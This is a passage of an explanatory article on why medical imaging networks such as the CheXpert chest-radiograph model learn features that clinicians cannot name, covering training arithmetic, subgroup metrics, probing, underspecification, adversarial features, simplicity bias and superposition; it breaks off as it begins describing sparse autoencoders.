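# Why neural networks learn features people cannot name, and what this means for understanding medical models

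## What a network's features are, and what it means to have no name for one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs match answers people supplied. Networks that read medical images take in an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a slide of tissue and return a score for each disease of interest. Older programs used measurements that engineers had chosen, such as the coarseness of a texture. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains to radiologists that a neural network derives its own measurements from the labelled images. Researchers call these measurements features, and many of them correspond to nothing in a radiology textbook. Some reflect how or where someone took the picture, some carry information about the patient that doctors do not see, and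 a few have turned out to reflect disease biology that medicine had overlooked.

### From pixels to a score

Suppose a 50-year-old woman has a pleural effusion, a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall, on her left side. On her chest radiograph, a radiologist sees a white area at the base of the left lung, where the fluid hides the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. A computer stores the same picture as a grid of brightness values. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 Stanford patients. The network they trained on it takes images of 320 by 320 pixels, so the woman's radiograph enters as 102,400 numbers.

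Their network is convolutional. It slides kernels, small grids of weights, typically three by three, across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies the nine brightness values under a kernel by the nine weights and adds up the products. One kernel gives large sums at horizontal edges, another at vertical ones. Each kernel's sums form a map. The computer sets negative sums to zero, shrinks the maps (often by keeping only the largest value in each small block) and passes them to the next layer, whose kernels combine edges into larger patterns. After many layers, the computer averages each map over all positions, which leaves one number per map. In DenseNet-121, the design that Irvin and colleagues chose, 1,024 numbers remain.

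These numbers are activations, and the whole list is the network's representation of the radiograph at that layer. The last layer multiplies each activation $h_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{1024}h_{1024} + b$$

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The CheXpert network has 14 such outputs, one for each label, all computed from the same 1,024 activations.

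Training sets the weights. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that searched the radiologists' written reports for the 14 observations and marked each as positive, negative or uncertain, so the label on the woman's radiograph comes from what a radiologist wrote about it. For a label $y$ of 1 (effusion) or 0 (none), the error is

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the network gives her a score of 0.6, the error is 0.51; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The computer then calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, $w := w - \alpha\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In the last layer the derivative is $(p-y)h_j$. With a score of 0.6 and a label of 1 it is $-0.4\,h_j$, so the step raises the weight on every unit that was active for this radiograph, and most for the units that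 were most active. The computer continues the calculation backwards through the earlier layers and adjusts their kernels in the same way. Over many thousands of images, the kernels develop patterns that help to predict the labels.

### Measures of performance

Researchers test the finished network on patients who were not in its training data. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two patients with effusions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient with the effusion scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC measures only how well the network ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists ranking as one of five domains of performance. Another is calibration,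 which is how closely the scores match the actual rates of disease. In a well-calibrated network, 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have the disease.

A clinic needs a yes or a no, so someone has to pick a threshold for the network's score. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the network in the example detects one effusion out of two, so its sensitivity is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease who score above the threshold, which is also one in two in the example.

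Averages can hide differences between subgroups, meaning sets of patients who share a characteristic such as age, sex or type of scanner. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and set a single threshold for everyone. The AUC for effusion was 0.86 in both White and Black patients, but sensitivity was 77% in White patients and 71% in Black patients, so a doctor using that threshold would miss a larger share of effusions in Black patients. The false positive rate was also lower in Black patients (16% against 21%). The network therefore ranked patients within each group about equally well but gave Black patients lower scores overall.

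Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the predefined subgroup where it does worst. A network that is right on 95% of 900 radiographs of standing patients and on 60% of 100 radiographs of bedridden ones has an average accuracy of 91.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) made this measure central to its experiments because large networks can do very well on average and still consistently fail on atypical groups.

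External validation tests a model on patients from places that supplied no training data. When Glocker and colleagues tested their Stanford-trained network on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of radiographs from a Boston hospital, its sensitivity for the label "no finding" among White patients was 69%, compared with 75% for a network trained on that hospital's own radiographs. Such a gap suggests that something in the training images did not carry over, but researchers have to look at the network's features to identify what it was.

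### Features and concepts

A feature is a property of the input that a network measures internally. Researchers usually picture it as a direction among the activations. If $h$ is the list of 1,024 numbers for the woman's radiograph and $v$ is another list of the same length, then $v \cdot h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how strongly the property that $v$ represents is present in her image. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses this picture and gives each feature a direction and a strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers also use the word for single units and for components of larger circuits inside the network, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

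The word "feature" can also mean either something in the picture or something in the machine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses two terms from philosophy to separate these meanings. The content of a representation is what it stands for, and the vehicle is the physical or numerical thing that represents it. For the woman's radiograph, the content might be the white area at the base of the lung, and the vehicle the direction along which the activations grow as that area gets larger. Anyone can label a vehicle, if only as "unit 512", so the difficulty is in naming the content.

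A concept, by contrast, is a category that people use and can teach to one another, such as "pleural effusion". Networks sometimes learn features that match concepts without being trained to do so. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that was trained only to sort photographs into categories, but formed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies that helped it recognise cars. Some researchers make this match part of the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, uses "feature" only for a representation that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. That definition rules out unnamed features, but the broader sense includes features for which clinicians have no term and no agreed description.

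A diagnostic network is opaque because of its features. Its last step is a weighted sum, which is no more complicated than many risk scores that doctors work out by hand. Reyes, Meier and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that a doctor can follow a linear formula for cancer risk based on smoking, age and family history because she knows what each input is. Such a formula becomes hard to follow when the inputs are inscrutable or run into the thousands. The network's 1,024 activations are numerous and unlabelled, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because networks store more features than they have units.

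### Four ways of lacking a name

"Humans cannot name it" can describe four quite different situations.

People may be unable to perceive the pattern. For example, networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest radiograph, while expert radiologists cannot. But Glocker and colleagues note that radiologists are not trained to do this, so their failure does not show that the pattern is impossible for people to see.

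In other cases, people may see the pattern clearly but have no word for it. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicted survival from slides of colorectal cancer. It led researchers to a pattern that had no name until they called it the tumour adipose feature. Pathologists then learned to find it themselves.

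Sometimes a word exists for a feature but refers to something other than disease. A network may raise its effusion score because it detects a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the fluid out. Every radiologist can name a chest drain, and CheXpert has a label, "Support Devices", for tubes and lines, which is positive in 56% of its training studies. But nobody has a name for the drain's role in the diagnosis, because nobody expected it to have a role. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease, and that fails when conditions change. Shortcuts often arise from a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the label, such as a portable scanner that a hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients.

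Finally, the pattern may have no short description. The network in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* estimated the age of healthy adults from chest radiographs to within 2.1 years on average, and the regions that mattered most included the spine, the first ribs, the aortic arch, the heart, the rib cage and the soft tissue of the flank. These parts and the network's output, age, all have ordinary names, but the rule for weighing the parts against one another may be too long for anyone to state or teach.

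What a hospital should do depends on which of these cases it faces. Practice may help readers who do not yet see a pattern, and a new term may be enough if they can already see it. If the feature is a drain, the hospital should check whether the score holds up without it. If the description runs to thousands of terms, neither practice nor vocabulary will help much. Heat maps, the most common tool for inspecting networks, cannot be used to distinguish these cases. A heat map marks the regions of an image said to have influenced a prediction. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, this addresses where a feature is, but not what it looks like or what physical thing it corresponds to. A bright patch over the base of the woman's left lung would be consistent with fluid, the end of a drain, or a texture that nobody has described.

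### Encoding and reliance

Finding information inside a network does not show that the network's output depends on it. For example, a network encodes a patient's age if someone can read the age out of its activations, but it relies on age only if its output changes when that information changes.

Suppose the representation has two activations, $a$ and $b$, the effusion score depends on $a + b$, and the patient's age equals $30 + 10(a - b)$. The woman's radiograph gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so the formula gives her age as 50. A second radiograph, in which she is 70 and nothing else has changed, gives $a = 4$ and $b = 0$. The formula now gives 70, but $a + b$ is still 4, so the effusion score is the same. The model encodes age exactly but does not rely on it, even though it computes the score from the same activations that encode age. If training had made the score depend on $2a + b$ instead,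 that total would have risen from 7 to 8, and the model would rely on age.

Real networks encode age without being trained to. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect effusion, froze them, and fitted a new last layer, called a probe, to predict age from the frozen activations. The probe's estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everybody and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. The team then varied how strongly the networks encoded age and how closely age was linked to effusion in the training data. Networks with similar probe errors could differ greatly in how much their performance varied with age. Among those with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by only 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training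 data was balanced, but by 47% per decade when patients with effusions were about 11 years older than the rest.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, have since measured both encoding and use in six foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. For each characteristic, they removed from the representation whatever a weighted sum could use to predict it, refitted the classifiers for ten radiographic findings, and recorded how far the classifiers' AUC fell. Removing heart failure lowered it most, by 0.018, although a probe could predict heart failure with an AUC of only 0.774. Sex was far easier to predict (0.942), but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Removing age lowered it by 0.012, so these models, unlike the invented one above,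 did make some use of age. The method removes only what a weighted sum can find, and a more flexible probe could still predict sex from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.97. Refitting also lets other features compensate for the removed one, so a small drop is weaker evidence about the original classifier than about what a new one would need.

Whether information counts as encoded also depends on what is reading it. The raw pixels contain the woman's age too, in the sense that a large enough network could extract it. *Use and usability* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information that is present, information in a usable form, and information that is actually used. It cautions that the usual linear probe assumes one particular format. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing for actual use by removing or changing the information and checking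 whether the later computation changes as expected.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and keeps separate activations for each, to count black shapes. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then transplanted the activations of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though a probe read the count from those activations poorly. In the final layers, a probe read the count with over 90% accuracy, but the transplant had no effect. Counting shapes in synthetic images is far simpler than reading a radiograph, but the result shows that a failed probe does not prove that a network ignores something.

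## Why training does not favour features that people can name

A network comes to rely on whatever lowers its training error, and the formula for that error contains only the label and the score. As in the last layer of the CheXpert network, the derivative for the weight on a feature $x$ is $-(y-p)x$, so each training step adds $\alpha(y-p)x$ to that weight. Suppose half of the training patients have an effusion, and $x$ averages $m$ in those patients and $-m$ in the rest. Before training, all weights are zero and every patient scores 0.5, so $y-p$ is 0.5 for patients with an effusion and −0.5 for the others. The average step is then $\alpha m/2$. For a feature with the same average in both groups, the average step is zero. Later, the weight moves only if the feature varies with the errors that remain, and the weights settle once the average of $(y-p)x$ is zero for every feature.

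This calculation does not include what $x$ means to a radiologist. That meaning doesn't affect the earlier layers either, because the computer adjusts their kernels with the same error signal. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, conclude that training favours neither of two features that reduce the error equally well. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, similarly argue that when a classifier is trained on photographs of animals, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to it than any other pattern that predicts the label as well.

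### A known sign and an unnamed texture

Suppose a computer takes two measurements from each chest radiograph. One measures a known sign of effusion, the hidden corner at the base of the lung. The other measures a texture that nobody has described. The sign averages 1 in patients with an effusion and −1 in those without, while the texture averages 2 and −2. Within each group, the two measurements vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1.

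The expected error is lowest when the total $z$ equals the logarithm of the odds of an effusion. For two groups of equal size and one measurement with averages of $m$ and $-m$, this is

$$z = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2} = 2mx$$

The contributions of independent measurements add up, so the best rule is $z = 2x_{\text{sign}} + 4x_{\text{texture}}$. A patient whose sign is at 1, the typical value for an effusion, but whose texture is at −1 has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12, because the texture outweighs the sign. The sign alone gives the right answer for 84.1% of patients, the texture alone for 97.7%, and the two together for 98.7%. Swapping the names of the two measurements would not change any of these numbers.

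### A hundred weak cues

An unnamed feature can combine many weak cues. For example, an image might contain a hundred independent cues, such as slight differences in brightness at a hundred places, each with a variance of 1 and an average of 0.1 in patients with an effusion and −0.1 in the others. A single cue classifies 54% of patients correctly. The best rule gives every cue the same weight, 0.2, so it is equivalent to adding them up. The sum averages 10 in patients with an effusion and −10 in the others. Its standard deviation is also 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The averages therefore lie one standard deviation from zero, as they do for the known sign, and the accuracy is again 84%.

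Nobody could name what this rule detects, because a full description would list a hundred cues that each hardly matter. Leaving out any one cue lowers the accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, and fifty cues still reach 76%. Training would still include the cues, because a network that combined them with the known sign would be right for 92% of patients.

Real images contain weak cues of this kind. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes a linear classifier that learned to tell two handwritten digits apart. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, and accuracy rose as more of these pixels became available. Some of the correlations may have been noise, which a small training set can contain by chance.

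### How medicine selects its signs

Clinical signs, by contrast, come into use only after someone has seen the pattern, described it well enough for a colleague to find it in another patient, and persuaded others that it deserves a place among the limited number of things a doctor can check. A doctor would not notice a cue that is right 54% of the time. Even a doctor who tracked it would need about 630 patients before its accuracy was two standard errors above chance, compared with nine for the clear sign. And a doctor who knew about all hundred cues still could not add them up by eye.

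This history of clinical signs is conjecture, but the arithmetic limits what an unaided observer could have found. CheXpert has more than enough images to reveal a cue with a four-point advantage. The few signs that people can see and teach should therefore be a small part of what predicts disease in an image.

Training does not discourage the use of known signs either. In the two-measurement example, the known sign kept a weight of 2 although the texture was stronger. Labels taken from radiologists' reports, like those in CheXpert, should even favour known signs, because the signs radiologists look for tend to predict what they write. A diagnostic network is therefore likely to contain some features that match clinical signs and others that do not.

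### Equally accurate networks with different features

Each example so far has a single best set of weights, but with real training data, several sets are often equally good. Suppose the known sign and the texture always have the same value in the training images, with averages of 1 and −1. Any two weights that add up to 2 then give the same scores. The derivative is the same for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A network that starts with weights of 0.5 for the sign and −0.5 for the texture ends with 1.5 and 0.5, while one that starts with those values swapped ends with 0.5 and 1.5.

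Both networks give a score of 0.88 to a patient whose sign and texture both have a value of 1. If the texture is absent from images at a new hospital, its value is 0, and the first network scores the same patient 0.82 while the second scores her 0.62. No test on images from the original hospital could have revealed this difference.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. To detect this, they trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices made in training). They checked that the copies performed alike on ordinary test data, then compared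 them under new conditions.

Researchers trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

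The team also tested ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A similar test of ten skin-disease networks gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was larger than chance would readily explain in only one of the four types tested. D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

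In a third medical test, 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by amounts that varied between networks. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the changes mostly reversed different decisions.

A model can be underspecified even when its inputs have names. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predicted eye pressure from known genetic variants. The scores differed in which variants they used to represent groups that people tend to inherit together. They performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied widely on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". A score's performance in one group was only weakly related to its performance in the other (a rank correlation of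 0.135).

When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the equally accurate networks may be better than others, and choosing among them need not reduce accuracy. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, and it performed just as well on ordinary test data. The problem is different when a misleading cue, such as a surgeon's ink marks around suspicious moles, is the best predictor in the training data. Every accurate network should then use the cue, and retraining with a new seed would not help. Fel and colleagues still treat underspecification as a central problem in 2026, and propose penalties during training to determine which features a network relies on.

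The experiments with repeated training mostly measured the networks' behaviour, so they seldom identified the features that differed. Their results still mean that a description of one network's features may not fit another network trained on the same images.

### Predictive patterns that tiny changes can reverse

Small changes to the inputs can easily mislead the rule that uses a hundred weak cues. If someone lowers every cue by 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, the sum for patients with an effusion averages −10 instead of 10, and the rule detects 16% of them instead of 84%. Lowering the known sign by 0.2 would only reduce its detection rate to 79%. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes a similar trade-off between one feature that matches the label 90% of the time and many weak features that together predict it more accurately. A classifier that uses only the first feature is less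 accurate but harder to mislead with small changes.

Image networks have the same weakness. An adversarial example is an image in which someone has changed the pixels so slightly that people do not notice, yet the network gives a wrong label. Researchers had often regarded such errors as quirks of the network or of limited training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes alter patterns that really do predict the label. With labels of $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

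$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the team picked a wrong class at random for each photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the photographs in the new training set looked mislabelled. The team trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

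In a second version, they chose the new label by a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible shape of a dog then predicted "cat" during training, which would mislead the network on the real test photographs. The table gives the accuracy on those photographs for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
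|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The altered pixels must therefore have carried information that also holds in ordinary photographs, even though people looking at the training set saw only wrong labels.

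Several researchers challenged this interpretation. Gabriel Goh showed that with random labels, a little of the visible information can leak into the new training set and account for some of the accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible information indicates the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so predictive features do not explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the main findings.

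Later critics have asked whether these patterns should count as features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that usefulness to one kind of classifier is too narrow a test, and proposes checking whether a pattern is also useful under other methods of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue instead that networks store more features than they have units, so the features interfere with one another, and small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in one. On this account, a network can learn from the relabelled photographs because the altered pixels contain mixtures of useful features.

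Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. Nobody has a way to set the overlap directly in a real image network, so there they could run only the second test, using an indirect measure of overlap. If they are right, an attack that looks like noise may be a blend of features that people could name separately.

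People may also be able to name a pattern that is easy to reverse. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives the example of the texture of a dog's nose, which small changes can disrupt but which is also part of the dog's visible shape. The relabelling experiment used everyday photographs, and measured how well patterns predicted the label and how easily they changed. It is strong evidence that networks can learn from information that people overlook, but it does not show how much of that information exists in radiographs or whether people could learn to describe it.

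### Which features networks learn first

The calculation at the start of this section treats all equally predictive features alike, but networks learn some of them more easily than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For example, a measurement that is high in disease and low in health needs one cut-off, but it needs two if both very high and very low values indicate disease.

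The gradient helps to explain why the second kind is harder to learn. If high and low values are equally common among the sick, the measurement has the same average in sick and healthy patients. The average first step for a single weight is then zero, even if two cut-offs would separate the groups perfectly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains that in the network Shah and colleagues analysed mathematically, the gradient kept pushing in one direction for the simple feature and fluctuated for the complex one.

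In their main image experiment, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained four kinds of network on these pairs, including DenseNet-121, the design used for CheXpert. All four reached 100% accuracy. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers, while replacing the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

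The bias persisted when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another artificial dataset, one simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several complex features each allowed 100%. Networks trained on only the complex features reached 100%, but networks that were also given the simple feature used only that one and stayed at about 95%. Neither combining several networks nor training them to resist adversarial changes solved the problem.

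The factor $y-p$ is part of the explanation. At the start of training, it is 0.5 for a patient with an effusion. Once an easily learned feature has raised her score to 0.99, it is 0.01, so the gradient from her radiograph for learning any other feature is only a fiftieth as large. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how common features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift in the points allowed the horizontal axis alone to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis, which it had used before.

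The most extreme results come from data that researchers designed to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs and, by examining the strongest components of what networks had learned, found networks that did use the photographs, so the bias is better understood as a strong tendency than as a law.

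Researchers also mean different things by "simple". *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several definitions that are not equivalent, including how sharply a network's output varies and how many linear regions it divides its inputs into. Many studies define simplicity by frequency. In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* found that networks learned either from a few low-frequency components or from many high-frequency ones. The second case resembles the hundred weak cues, where each cue is simple but the full list is long.

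*Position* (2026), a review of research on how networks develop during training, reports that they typically learn differences in averages first, such as a brighter lung base in patients with effusions. They then learn differences in how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complicated relationships among many pixels. The review cautions that networks may actually favour patterns that occur often, which would look like a bias towards simplicity if frequent patterns in nature or in collected data also tend to be simple. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) offers a simplified mathematical model of learning in which each layer keeps the combinations of existing features that stand out most when the statistics are weighted by the label.

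None of these definitions depends on whether people have a word for a pattern. A faint change in brightness from one side of an image to the other is simple, but radiologists have no reason to name it. They call a lung nodule with spiky edges "spiculated", although its outline is complicated.

The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to writing the shortest possible message that contains both a rule and the corrections to its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per patient, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.2. The simple rule gives the shorter message until there are 3,000 patients, and the complex rule does after that. In experiments on partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found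 that networks changed features in the order this theory predicts.

More data can therefore lead a network to replace a crude shortcut with a better feature. It can also make complicated cues about a picture's setting worth learning, and Marty and colleagues found that, under some conditions, a smaller training set prevented a network from learning them. A larger collection of radiographs may improve a network's predictions without making its features easier to name.

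## Why one unit carries several meanings, and how sparse autoencoders separate them

Even a feature that people could easily name may have no unit of its own in a network. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in networks small enough to inspect completely.

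### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, but the network needs to record three findings on a chest radiograph: fluid at the base of the lung, a pacemaker and a rib fracture. Each finding has a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The network can give each finding a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$w_1=(1,\,0), \qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

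The representation $h$ is the sum of the directions of the findings present. The overlap between two directions, $w_i \cdot w_j$, is −0.5 for every pair here. To read out a finding, the next layer computes the overlap between $h$ and that finding's direction, then applies a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

If a woman has only the effusion, $h$ equals $w_1$. Its overlaps with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct readout of 1, 0 and 0. If she also has a pacemaker, the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readout gives both findings at half strength. If she has all three findings, their directions cancel, and her radiograph has the same representation as one with no findings.

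| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout for fluid | Readout for pacemaker | Readout for fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fluid and pacemaker | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 changes with all three findings and unit 2 with two, so neither unit corresponds to a single finding. Turning all three directions by 30 degrees leaves every readout the same, but unit 2 then has a value of 0.5 for fluid alone and also for a pacemaker alone. A person who looked through the images that activate unit 2 would find both fluid and pacemakers.

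A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features at right angles in two units. If the feature directions are at 45 degrees to the units' axes, each unit responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

### When sharing pays off

Sharing works best when features are rare. Suppose each of the three findings appears in 5% of radiographs, independently of the others. The readout is wrong only when at least two occur together, which happens in 0.7% of images. A network that gave two findings a unit each and ignored the third would be wrong in 5% of images. If every finding appeared in half of the images, both arrangements would be wrong half the time.

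The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained made the same trade-off. Each network compressed a list of artificial features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then rebuilt the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Training minimised the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two units, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

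Larger layers have room for many more directions with little overlap. For $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, but only 0.03 for 10,000 directions in the 1,024 dimensions of the CheXpert network's last representation. Directions chosen at random in that many dimensions also typically overlap by about 0.03.

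Superposition can also make a linear probe miss a feature that is present. Suppose two independent, equally rare features share one dimension in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues calculate that a weighted sum can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, while a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

Medical findings often occur together, which makes them harder to separate. In the toy networks Elhage and colleagues studied, when two features tended to appear together and the network had room for only one, it stored a single feature that combined them. By analogy, a diagnostic network might store "fluid with a drain" as one feature. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

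### Radiologists' names for single units

Researchers first tried to understand medical networks one unit at a time. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four networks to recognise cancer in patches of mammograms, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89. The labels recorded only whether a patch contained cancer. For each unit, they collected the patches that activated it most and highlighted the regions responsible. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist described what they saw, and the team compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammogram reports.

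Many units matched signs that radiologists use, such as masses with spiky edges, calcifications and distorted tissue. One responded to the chest muscle, which has a name but is not a sign of cancer. Some units mixed masses with calcifications, as the toy model suggests they might, and others had no clear connection with breast cancer.

A follow-up study, *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), gives a rough idea of how many units experts cannot name. The network had 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, too many for experts to label, so the researchers selected the 20 most frequently influential units for each of three classes: normal, benign and malignant. They measured a unit's influence on a decision by multiplying its highest activation by its weight for the chosen class. A radiologist and a medical physicist then examined the 60 selected units. At least one of them could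 name a medical phenomenon for 45 units, leaving a quarter unnamed.

The name experts gave a unit did not always explain what it contributed to a decision. When the network misclassified one benign mass as malignant, the most influential unit was one the experts had linked to calcified vessels, a harmless finding. The experts had named each unit based on the images that activated it most strongly, and weaker activations may have had other causes.

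### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions shared among units, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers freeze the original network, run many images through it and record the activations $x$ at one layer. They then train the autoencoder on these activations, without labels.

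Its encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength:

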